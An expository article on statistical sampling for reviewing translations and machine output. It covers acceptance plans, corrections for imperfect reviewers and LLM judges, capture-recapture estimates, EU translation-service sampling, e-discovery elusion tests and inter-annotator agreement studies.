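Often the client only needs to decide whether to accept the work, not to know its error rate. Manufacturers have long faced the same decision with batches of goods, and the international standard ISO 2859 provides sampling plans for it. Each plan sets in advance how many units to inspect and how many bad ones to allow. Lommel and colleagues point to this standard for very small samples, but leave its application to translation for future work.

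The principle is simple enough to work through. The client first says which error rate counts as good and which as bad, for example 1% and 5% of segments. Any plan then carries two risks. The producer's risk is the chance that a good text fails, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a bad one passes. Both follow from the probability of drawing a given number of bad segments:

| Plan | Producer's risk (a text with 1% errors fails) | Consumer's risk (a text with 5% errors passes) |
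|---|---|---|
| Read 15 segments, allow no errors | 14% | 46% |
| Read 200 segments, allow three | 14% | 0.9% |
| Read 200 segments, allow five | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The one-page plan passes almost half of the bad texts, even though it allows no errors. With 200 segments, the client and the translator can bargain over the error limit. Lowering it reduces the client's risk of accepting a bad text but raises the translator's risk of having a good one rejected. Only a larger sample reduces both risks.

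The automatic-fail rule for critical errors is also an acceptance plan, one that allows no critical errors in the sample. Its weakness is the consumer's risk, the chance that a bad text passes. If one segment in 1,000 contains a critical error, a text passes a check of 300 random segments 74% of the time, even if the reviewer catches every error in them.

### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

Reviewers miss errors, and they also mark correct segments as wrong. For example, a reviewer might catch 60% of errors (a sensitivity of 0.6) and wrongly flag 3% of correct segments (a specificity of 0.97). If 2% of a text's segments contain an error, this reviewer correctly flags 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% of all segments and wrongly flags another 0.03 × 98% = 2.9%. The flagged rate is 4.1%, about twice the true error rate, even though the reviewer missed 40% of the errors, and only 29% of the flags are correct.

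Someone who knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity can recover the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0414 − 0.03) ÷ 0.57 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They count a correct answer, not an error, as "positive", so anyone using their figures here has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

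The formula is exact, but when errors are rare the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity is 0.98 instead of 0.97, the same flagged rate implies that 3.7% of segments are bad. If it is 0.96, the rate implies that only 0.25% are bad, about a fifteenth as many. To measure the specificity to within one point, someone more reliable would have to recheck about 1,100 correct segments that the reviewer had judged.

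Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their variance formula. Write f for the flagged rate among n segments, t for the true rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. If the reliable judge has rechecked m₀ correct segments and m₁ bad ones, then:

variance = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

The second term usually dominates when errors are rare, because (1 − t)² is then close to 1. The divisor is the square of Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags good and bad segments equally often. As J approaches 0, the margin grows without limit.

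A low sensitivity also weakens the bound from a clean sample. If the reviewer catches only 60% of critical errors, the upper bound after 300 unflagged segments is 1.7% instead of 1%, or about 166 errors in 10,000 segments. Only experiments can measure how often expert readers miss errors.

### Estimating what nobody found

Two people who read the same text independently can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

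Suppose one reader finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reader found 18 of the first reader's 30, or 60%. If that is also the share of all errors that the second reader found, then the 24 are 60% of the total, which must be 40:

total = (errors found by the first reader × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain. By the usual approximation, the total could be as high as 45, which would leave nine.

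This assumes that the second reader is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reader found it. In practice, some errors are hard for both readers to find. If the text contained 20 more errors that only a tax lawyer would notice, and neither reader was one, the three counts would be the same, and the estimate would still be 40 when the true number of errors was 60.

The formula can underestimate the number of errors even when readers are able to find all of them. Suppose a text has 40 obvious errors, each of which a reader finds 80% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, each of which a reader finds 10% of the time. On average, each of two readers finds 36 errors, and 26 of these are found by both, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives an estimate of about 50 errors, when there are 80. Readers with the same training tend to miss the same errors, and so may two automated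 checkers built on similar language models.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one reader concentrates on numbers and the other on terminology, they will find few of the same errors and the formula will give too high a total. False alarms also raise it. If each reader reported five, with none in common, the estimate would rise from 40 to 56. Someone therefore has to confirm each error before doing the calculation.

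Comparing two overall scores is less informative. Gladkoff, Han and Nenadic (2023), in *Student's t-Distribution*, describe a project in which two reviewers scored a translation at 76.85 and 81.99, on either side of the pass mark of 80. The average is 79.4, and the method they recommend for very small samples gives it a margin of error of ±7.9 points at 80% confidence. At the usual 95%, the margin would be about ±33 points. Both margins reflect only how far the reviewers differ, so an error that both overlooked does not affect them.

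Planted errors can also measure what a reviewer misses. A colleague inserts, say, 20 errors into a copy of the text. If the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 24 real errors, the reviewer's sensitivity appears to be 60%, and the total number of real errors 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. But 20 planted errors measure sensitivity only to within about 21 percentage points, so the estimated total ranges from 29 to 62.

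The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find, and the reviewer catches only 30% of the real errors, the true total is 80. One advantage over comparing two readers is that the colleague can choose what to plant. For example, deleting a condition from a clause or an event from a summary tests whether the reviewer notices such omissions.

### Combining an automated checker with a human sample

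An automated checker can judge every claim but makes mistakes, while people judge more reliably but can only check a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the small human sample to correct the checker's result on the large one. The method builds on a long-established technique from survey statistics:

estimate = checker's rate on all claims − (checker's rate − human rate on the claims that people judged)

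For example, a checker flags 8% of 2,000 claims. People judge a random 200 of them and flag 10%, while the checker flags 7% of the same 200. The checker is therefore three points too low on the sample, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. The margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(V₁ ÷ n + V₂ ÷ N)

V₁ is the variance of the difference between the checker's verdict and the human one, V₂ is the variance of the checker's verdicts, n is the number of claims that people judged, and N is the number that only the checker judged. Here the 200 claims that people judged are among the 2,000 that the checker judged, so 2,000 is a close approximation for N. Because n is much smaller than N, V₁ matters most, and it depends on how often the checker and the people disagree about individual claims.

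The margin of error depends on how many claims the checker and people both flagged, not only on the percentage each flagged. In the sample, the checker flagged 14 claims and people flagged 20. If both flagged 13 of the same claims, the margin is 3.0 percentage points. With ten in common it is 3.8, and with six it is 4.7. The 200 human judgments alone would give an estimate of 10% with a margin of 4.2 points, so using a checker that often flags the wrong claims makes the margin wider than using no checker.

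A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of that danger by weighting the checker, usually between 0 and 1, by how well it matches the human judgments. With ten claims in common, the weight is about 0.6, the estimate is 10.6% and the margin is 3.5 points. In large samples, the PPI++ estimate is never less precise than one based on the human judgments alone.

The gain can be worthwhile when predictions are good. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, showing that the Amazon had lost forest between 2000 and 2015 took 35 reliably labeled land parcels without satellite-based predictions and 21 with them.

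Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the gain when a language model is the judge:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N))

Here N is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between the model's judgments and the human ones. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using the model's judgments at all if ρ² is below 0.2. In the example with ten claims in common, ρ² is 0.32, and combining the 200 human judgments with the model's gives an estimate about as precise as 279 human judgments would give alone.

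Rare errors make a high correlation hard to reach. When 2% of the claims in a text contain errors, a checker with the sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.97 used above has a ρ² of only 0.16. Adding its verdicts on 2,000 claims to 200 human judgments would give about the same precision as 234 human judgments alone. Arawjo's suggested minimum of 30 human labels for each system under comparison is also too low for this purpose. At the same error rate, a random sample of 30 claims contains no errors more than half the time.

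The alternative is to correct the checker's flagged rate using its sensitivity and specificity. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples this is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used 10% of the human votes, between 41 and 49 per comparison, and two language models as judges. The 90% intervals for the share of votes a model won were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity and specificity correction. In some comparisons, the intervals from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true share. But the human votes alone would have given intervals of roughly 23 to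 26 points, so judges this weak did not improve precision.

Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge with their correction beats human labels alone. If the judge can grade unlimited answers and its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half the answers are wrong. Their formula implies that this threshold rises to 93% when a tenth are wrong and 98% when 2% are. For summaries, the most accurate of the five models Zhang and colleagues tested disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences.

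One advantage of the older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, is that it can stay accurate when the error rate changes. It did in simulations by Lee and colleagues, which assumed that the judge treated good and bad answers as before. Basic prediction-powered inference needs the human-checked claims to come from the same mix of good and bad claims as the rest, so reusing human labels from an earlier text with more errors biases the estimate.

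A judge's calibration on one model's answers may not hold for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's calibration for both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A fresh random sample from the text under review avoids this problem but requires more human work.

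Even a judge that agrees closely with people needs the correction. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems that did not differ, so tests should have found a difference only 5% of the time. With uncorrected yes-or-no verdicts, they found one about 37% of the time, even when the judge's agreement with people, after allowing for chance, was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge's remaining errors favoured one system, and a larger sample makes such a bias look more certain instead of removing it.

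All these methods assume the human verdicts are correct. If the people who judged the 200 claims missed a third of the errors, the corrected 11% estimates the share they would have flagged in all 2,000 claims, and the real error rate is higher. Perfect agreement between the checker and people is also weak evidence when the sample is small. If they agree on all 30 claims in a random sample, they could still disagree on almost 10% of the rest, by the 3 ÷ n rule.

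## How translation services and litigation teams sample their work

Translation services and litigation teams have long had to decide how much of a large body of text someone should read. Translation services usually require a second person to read everything, then make exceptions. Lawyers in big cases start with collections that nobody could read in full and have developed a test for the documents they set aside.

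### A second reader for every translation

ISO 17100, the main international standard for translation services, dates from 2015 and requires two checks. First the translator checks the whole translation. Barros (2017) explains in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* that another person then compares it with the original, corrects it and confirms that it suits its purpose. A vocabulary from ISO (2021) describes this second step, revision, as an examination of the entire text. Having a subject specialist read the translation without the original is optional.

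Translation companies can get certified under ISO 17100. Certification shows that a company's process includes a second reader, but it is little evidence of how many errors that reader misses.

The rule is expensive to follow. Barros, a senior reviser at the UN, found that its language services in New York had a second person revise only junior translators' work, largely as training, while experienced translators checked their own. Three certified companies also answered questions for the study, and compulsory revision was among the hardest changes they reported making.

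### What the European Commission reads in full

The European Commission's translation department, DGT, produces more than two million pages a year. All language versions of an EU law are equally valid, so a mistranslation can change what the law requires in one country.

The European Commission's *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (2017) sort texts into four categories: legal documents, policy and administrative documents, information for the public, and incoming material such as letters from national authorities. *Translation Quality, Quality Management and Agency* (Drugan, Strandvik and Vuorinen, 2018) reports that internal guidelines at DGT, the Commission's translation department, recommend a minimum level of checking for each category. The heads of translation units then usually decide how much checking each text gets, based on the harm an error could do. A text may get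 a lighter check if it is for internal use or mostly repeats passages that have already been checked.

At the other end, DGT can revise some texts in full, however good a sample looks. *Evaluation of outsourced translations* (Strandvik, 2017) gives binding legislation and speeches as examples. Strandvik, who was DGT's quality manager, adds that the translation department of the EU's Court of Justice revises every outsourced ruling in full because a partial check cannot guarantee that the ruling has the right legal effect.

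A service can also use a less thorough kind of check. DGT uses both revision, which compares the translation with the original, and review, which concentrates on the translation itself. Review is quicker, but someone who reads only the translation can notice a clumsy sentence and still overlook a missing one.

### The 10% sample

Outside contractors produced 36% of DGT's output in 2025, according to the European Commission, up from almost 30% in 2016. According to Strandvik, an in-house translator revises a 10% sample of each contractor translation and gives it one of five marks, from "very good" to "unacceptable". The marks feed into a ranking that decides which contractor gets the next offer of work. Biel (2017) reports in *Quality in institutional EU translation* that DGT updates this ranking every month.

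The European Parliament draws a random sample from each translation it receives. Lommel and colleagues report that samples in commercial work typically run from 500 to 5,000 words, and that some companies instead evaluate every tenth translation in full.

Checking a fixed percentage of each text gives much less precise estimates of the error rate for short texts than for long ones. At 15 sentences a page, 10% of a 20-page text is 30 sentences. If 7% of sentences contain an error, even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. For a 500-page text, 10% is 750 sentences and the margin is under two points.

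Under the contract that ran from 2012 to 2016, DGT staff checked two thirds of the outsourced pages beyond the 10% sample. They did so even though contractors had to deliver translations that DGT could use as they stood, and almost 95% of the translations received one of the top two marks.

When DGT looked into this, it found that departments did not dare rely on spot checks for high-risk documents. It also found reasons to doubt the marks. The department's time budget for evaluating a page was only a tenth of the time needed to translate it, compared with four tenths for revising it. Some evaluators therefore read the sample less thoroughly and gave the contractor the benefit of the doubt. Many gave good marks to translations that needed correction throughout, because they were still a useful starting point. A few were lenient with freelancers because they assumed freelancers had worse working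 conditions than they did. The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence of how many errors the translations contained.

New guidelines in 2016 described the evaluation as mainly a step towards paying the contractor, and stated that a 10% check does not guarantee the whole text. A poor mark now tends to lead to a longer check, while a very good one can end the checking. A second person reviews the marks for consistency without redoing the evaluation.

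Strandvik acknowledged that the field had no empirical evidence on whether a 10% sample was reliable, or whether 20% would be better. To find out, someone would have to fully revise a set of translations that had passed the sample check and count the remaining errors. DGT has some information of this kind. Drugan and colleagues mention a team that reports on corrections to published documents, and language departments that re-examine samples of finished work. But corrections only cover errors that somebody noticed and reported. Records like these show that an organisation can run such a system on millions of pages, and what its staff consider normal, but they seldom measure the errors that got through.

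### Rules for machine output

ISO 17100 does not cover post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation. ISO is now preparing a second edition. According to ATC's *ISO Blog 17100 Translation Services Review*, one open question is whether the post-editor counts as the translator or as the second reader. One person's work is enough if the post-editor counts as the second reader; otherwise, someone else still has to revise the text.

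The difference matters because the post-editor starts from the machine's version. A fluent mistranslation may influence how they read the original, and a later reader has a chance to catch the mistake.

Post-editing has its own standard, ISO 18587, which is also under revision. DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened a draft for public comment from September to November 2026. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output", which is broad enough to include the output of language models.

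The EU's Translation Centre (CdT), which serves the Union's agencies, sells a "light post-editing" service in which only one linguist reviews the machine translation. According to the Centre's brochure, the linguist checks for mistranslations and for important information that the machine added or left out. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* reports that the Centre's contractors must verify every segment, whatever its status in the translation software, so they cannot check only a sample.

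Translators at the Commission can use machine translation, and the usual quality rules apply to what they deliver. But most machine output never reaches a translator, so the rules on revision don't affect it. The Commission's own system, eTranslation, delivered 890 million pages in 2025, about 400 times as many as DGT produces in a year. EU staff and other users can run documents through it themselves. Drugan and colleagues warned in 2018 that Commission departments sometimes used machine translations without checking them.

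### How a contest over-sampled short documents

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) also relies on samples, because its organisers cannot pay people to judge every translation from every system. For some language pairs, judges have seen as little as an eighth of the test material. Lo and Knowles (2023), in *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, examined how the organisers chose these samples between 2019 and 2022.

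Segments drawn singly at random represented the test material well, but judges could not see the surrounding text. The organisers therefore began to draw whole documents. They limited document length, which sometimes excluded large parts of the test material. They also drew a separate sample for each system, so one system could be judged on easier text than another.

In 2022 they tried a compromise for many language pairs, drawing passages of up to ten consecutive segments. Such a passage can cover all of a short document but only a fifth of a 50-segment one, so long documents were often under-represented. For Ukrainian to Czech, documents of 50 segments or more made up 19% of the test material but only 4% of the sample. The effect was smaller for other pairs, such as English to German, where the share fell from 3% to 1%.

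Lo and Knowles propose sampling a passage from each document in proportion to its length, so that evaluators who can check 40% of the material check 40% of every document. To test this, they scored all the translations with automatic metrics and compared the ranking of systems on each sample with the ranking on the full material. Under one metric, the rankings differed for 34 of 43 language pairs with WMT's whole-document samples, and for 18 in a typical run with proportional passages.

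Part of that improvement may come from judging every system on the same text, which the whole-document samples did not do. The ten-segment passages also used the same text for every system, and the new method was no more stable than they were. The same metric changed the ranking for 8 of 12 language pairs under both methods. The clearer benefit of the new method is that long documents get their fair share of the sample. This matters if systems translate long documents worse, but the study could not fully test that because its metrics scored each segment without its context.

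A reviewer who reads one page from every chapter of a book repeats WMT's mistake if the chapters differ in length. The reviewer can correct for this by reading more pages from the longer chapters or giving their results more weight.

### Testing the discarded pile

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds. A large company may have to search millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents as relevant or not, and a program learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The lawyers then read down the ranking until they decide to stop, leaving the lower-ranked documents unread. A federal court in New York approved this approach in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

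The other side will want to know what is in the unread pile. In an elusion test, the lawyers read a random sample of it and count the relevant documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

Suppose the review has found 9,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones. The arithmetic is:

- elusion rate = 15 ÷ 1,500 = 1%
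- relevant documents missed = 1% × 100,000 = 1,000
- recall = 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 1,000) = 90%

The elusion rate is plausibly between 0.56% and 1.64%, by the methods of the previous section. That range implies about 560 to 1,640 missed documents and recall of roughly 85% to 94%.

A low elusion rate can mislead readers who don't know the size of the discard pile. If the lawyers had discarded a million documents, the same 1% would mean 10,000 missed documents and a recall of 47%.

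The calculation also assumes that the lawyers who read the sample recognise every relevant document. If they recognise only 70%, the 15 they found represent about 21, and recall is 86%. They may also be less alert if they know that the program has already rejected every document in the sample. A 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation addressed this by requiring a mix of 2,000 documents that the software had excluded and up to 1,000 that reviewers had already coded, half as relevant and half as not relevant. A subject expert then judged them all without knowing which was which. This also tests the reviewers' own coding decisions, which a sample of only the unread documents cannot do. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, though not the only sign of one.

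Recall counts every relevant document equally, but one memo can decide a case, so lawyers also look at what the 15 documents contain. Stopping is easier to justify if those documents repeat what the other 9,000 show than if one of them reveals a new issue.

The 2012 and 2018 decisions concerned programs that learn from lawyers' labels. A language model can instead sort documents by following written instructions, so approval of the older programs does not establish that its results are adequate. But the elusion test works the same way however the documents were sorted. If the lawyers rewrite the instructions after seeing the errors in a sample, they need a fresh sample to test the new version, because they used the first sample to write it.

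### Were human reviewers better?

Many lawyers assumed that reading every document was the safest method. Two studies cast doubt on this.

In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) re-examined a review from Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI, in which 225 lawyers had spent about four months on 1.6 million documents. Two new human teams re-reviewed a sample of 5,000, and two commercial systems also classified the documents. The human teams agreed with the original decisions on 76% and 72% of documents, and the systems on 83% and 84%.

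Like accuracy, raw agreement can be high even when reviewers disagree about which documents are relevant, if few of them are. The original lawyers had marked only about a tenth of these documents as relevant, so the overlap on relevant documents is more informative. Of the documents that either the original lawyers or the first new team marked relevant, both had marked 16%. Between the two new teams, the overlap was 28%.

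The main objection to the study is that it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Fallible reviewers made the original decisions under time pressure, so a system that matched them more closely was not necessarily right more often. The study does establish that a full human review is a weak standard for judging other methods.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, had a better standard. They used results from a 2009 research competition in which teams searched emails from the energy company Enron. A senior lawyer for each topic settled disputed decisions. The averages over five topics were:

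| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted review | 77% | 85% | 80% |
| Manual review | 59% | 32% | 36% |

In the computer-assisted reviews, people read only about 2% of the documents.

The comparison favoured the computers in some ways. Grossman and Cormack chose the most successful entries, and most of these came from a team at Cormack's own university. The manual reviewers were law students and staff of review companies, who may have known less about the topics than lawyers working on a real case. The senior lawyer ruled only on decisions that a team had appealed, and all other decisions counted as correct. The teams had a reason to appeal when the manual reviewers disagreed with them, but little reason to point out errors that both they and the reviewers had made.

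The study shows that some computer-assisted reviews did better than a typical manual review while people read far less, but it does not prove that software in general beats careful lawyers. In both methods, people supplied the judgments that the programs learned from or were measured against.

### Sampling the source to find omissions

A reviewer can find false statements by sampling claims from a summary or sentences from a translation. The same sample is nearly useless for finding omissions, because missing content can't be selected. To find omissions, the reviewer has to sample where the missing material would be, as in the elusion test, by drawing passages from the source and checking whether the output conveys them.

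Suppose a language model translates a document of 10,000 segments and silently drops 100 of them. A reviewer who samples 300 segments from the translation can't draw any of the missing ones and may not notice the gaps. If the reviewer instead samples 300 segments from the original and looks for each one in the translation, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. Comparing the segments with their translations also reveals mistranslations. The reviewer still needs to sample some segments from the translation, because anything the model invented has no counterpart in the original.

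In translation software that shows the source and the translation side by side, a missing segment is easy to spot because its cell is empty. The software helps less when the model has dropped half a sentence or merged several sentences into one.

A summary is harder to check because it is supposed to leave out most of the source. Before reading the summary, the reviewer should decide which of the sampled passages belong in it, since a fluent summary can make whatever it omits seem unimportant.

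Suppose a reviewer divides a 90,000-word book into 300 passages and samples 60 of them, which take about an hour and a quarter to read. The reviewer judges that 12 contain something the summary should mention, and finds that the summary covers nine of those. The estimated coverage is 75%, but with only 12 relevant passages the true figure could be below half or as high as about 95%. Most of the reading time went to the other 48 passages, which contained nothing the summary needed. If the client has listed in advance what the summary must contain, the reviewer can search the source for those items and check more relevant passages in the same time.

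Single passages can also be hard to judge out of context. A remark in chapter 3 of a novel may seem trivial until chapter 30 shows that it was a lie, so a reviewer who has read only the sample may wrongly excuse an output that omits it. Sampling suits documents whose parts make sense separately, such as a set of witness statements or a long contract, where a clause capping the seller's liability is clearly important even when read alone.

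The source for a legal draft may be short enough that the reviewer can check the draft against all of it instead of sampling. If the client's instructions fill one page, the reviewer can find the clause that carries out each instruction. With a precedent of 60 clauses, the reviewer can check whether the new draft includes each one and, if not, why.

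## How far expert readers of translations agree and what they miss

Translation services rely on a second reader to catch what the first one missed. How well this works depends on how many errors expert readers find. Researchers rarely have a complete list of the errors in a text, so they usually measure whether experts mark the same ones.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two readers check the same 1,000 sentences. Each flags 20, and eight of the flagged sentences are the same:

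| | Second reader flags | Second reader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| First reader passes | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 976 sentences, or 97.6%. But nearly all of these are sentences that neither flagged, and two people who flagged 20 sentences at random would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

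P(A) is the share of sentences on which the readers agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Each reader flags 2% of sentences and passes 98%, so P(E) is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Kappa is low here because errors are rare. If each reader had flagged 500 sentences and the two had still disagreed on 24, P(E) would be 0.5 and kappa 0.95. When errors are rare and both readers flag about equally often, kappa is close to the share of one reader's flags that the other also made, which here is 8 of 20.

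Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the rate that would result from shuffling all the verdicts among the sentences. Here the readers disagree on 2.4% of sentences and shuffling would give 3.9%, so alpha is also 0.39. Researchers often prefer alpha because it works with any number of readers, even if some judged only part of the material. It can also treat scores of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 4.

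Lommel, Popović and Burchardt (2014), in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, say that a measure usually needs agreement of at least 0.85 to be considered reliable. Agreement among translation judges is far below that. In the 2013 WMT contest, kappa between judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.46 for translations between English and Spanish or German. When judges saw the same item again, they agreed with their own earlier judgments at a kappa of at most 0.65.

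Two very different texts could produce the same table of verdicts and a kappa of 0.39. Suppose one text contains 50 errors and each reader found 20, including eight that both found. Both readers then missed 18. The other text might contain only the eight errors that both readers flagged, with the remaining flags being matters of taste.

### Why trained translators mark different errors

Lommel, Popović and Burchardt asked professional translators to mark errors in 150 sentences for each of four language directions (English to Spanish, English to German, and the reverse of each). Earlier reviewers had judged that each sentence needed one to three corrections. Three to five translators worked on each direction, using an early list of MQM error types, written guidelines and a training webinar. Agreement between pairs of translators, measured by kappa word by word, ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and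 averaged 0.30.

Some of this disagreement was harmless. In one Spanish sentence, two translators both saw that the words for "first-year student of PPE" (a degree course) were in the wrong order, but only one included "of PPE" in the marked passage. Translators also chose different labels for the same problem, especially "mistranslation" and "terminology". Word-by-word kappa counts both differences as disagreement, even though a client would get the same correction.

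Translators also disagreed about whether a sentence contained any error. In 8% to 15% of sentence comparisons, depending on the language direction, one marked an error and the other marked none. In the Spanish-to-English translations, one translator marked 98 errors in total and another marked 255.

In one example, a machine had translated "You're" into Spanish as "Es", which generally can't mean that. Two of the three translators did not mark the error. The third marked it as a grammatical agreement error, though "mistranslation" would have fitted the guidelines better. Lommel, Popović and Burchardt responded to such problems with better guidelines and a decision tree for choosing labels, but expected some disagreement to remain whatever they did.

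### Who reads, and what they compare

Expertise makes a large difference. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues re-evaluated translations from WMT's 2020 contest, along with professional human translations of the same texts. They compared ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs. Professional translators marked MQM errors with the whole document in view. A separate group of professionals scored each segment from 0 to 6, as did crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

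Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers put a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh. The contest's own crowd workers had ranked that human translation last of nine, though they had compared it with another English translation instead of the Chinese original.

The crowd workers seemed to prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The professionals ranked one human translation into German, a deliberately free paraphrase, above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Both groups used the same scale, so the difference probably comes from the readers, although each segment had three professional scores and only one from the crowd. The machine translations are from 2020, so the study is better evidence about readers than about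 current systems.

Even professionals can mark an error in one translation and overlook it in another. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had three annotators mark errors in news translations, first one translation at a time and later with two translations of the same text side by side. They measured how consistently an annotator marked an error that both translations contained:

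| | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 27% | 68% |
| English to German | 45% | 79% |

Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from one Chinese-English system and found that annotators comparing translations side by side had marked many accuracy errors that they had missed when working on one translation at a time. The annotators also agreed more about which translation was better, with alpha rising from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. The two rounds were about a year apart, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

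A reviewer with only one translation could produce a second with a different system and compare the two. Differences would point to places worth checking, but the comparison would not reveal an error that both systems made.

### Judging whole documents

Readers might be expected to agree more when they can see the whole text. Castilho (2020), in *On the Same Page?*, tested this with five professional translators, who judged machine translations of English news into Brazilian Portuguese. Each translator scored 500 shuffled sentences one by one, and 32 complete documents, also about 500 sentences, with a single score per document. The table shows kappa for the two main pairs of translators:

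| Question | Pair | Sentences | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the meaning survives? | A | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| | B | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| How fluent is the translation? | A | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| | B | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Which of two translations is better? | A | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| | B | 0.29 | 0.22 |

When translators scored whole documents, their agreement about meaning, the question closest to faithfulness, was no better than chance. One translator judged that little of the meaning of an article about golf survived, another that most of it did, and a third that all of it did. Castilho suggests that it is hard to choose one score consistently because a document mixes good, passable and poor sentences. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only five translators.

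The translators agreed that nearly every document contained at least one error, which is unsurprising for texts of about 15 sentences. Kappa is useless in such a case, because when both readers mark every document as containing an error, observed and expected agreement are both 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. The translators found whole documents much more tiring to judge.

WMT now combines the two approaches. The 2025 contest provided whole documents of several paragraphs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For most language pairs with human evaluation, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation, marking errors and scoring each segment with the document in view.

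People who see a whole document do not necessarily score it as a whole. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,420 judgments from ten professional English-Korean translators, using WMT's 2025 texts. Some documents were translated by a single system, while others took each segment from a different system, so names, terms and politeness levels could change between sentences.

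The mixed documents scored 86.9 out of 100 on average and the coherent ones 86.1. Annotators marked about 2.4 errors per segment in the mixed documents and 2.3 in the coherent ones. But when a separate test asked three raters which passage in each of 102 pairs read like the work of a single translator, they chose the coherent one 87% of the time.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the scoring method is at fault, because it gives annotators no place to record a problem with the document as a whole. The study covers one language pair and one method, and its mixed documents are an extreme kind of inconsistency. MQM has error types for inconsistent terms, but no one has shown that it would do better. Still, a reviewer who wants to know whether a long translation is consistent should ask that as a separate question, because an average of segment scores may not reveal inconsistency.

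### Judging books

Human evaluations of whole translated books appear to be rare. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) came closer than most by using roughly the first 8,000 words, or about 30 pages, of each of 15 recent novels. It compared published English translations from French, Polish and Japanese with versions by a team of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Two keen readers judged each book, first reading both versions in full and then comparing them in passages of about 300 words.

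After reading the full excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, too few to rule out chance. In the passage comparisons, they preferred it in 522 of 772. They could not reliably identify the machine translation, guessing correctly in 17 of 30 cases.

The two readers of a book preferred the same full excerpt for only six of the 15 books, slightly less often than chance would predict. They agreed on 64% of individual passages, and on 80% of those where both considered one version significantly better. As in Castilho's study, people agreed more about short passages than about long texts.

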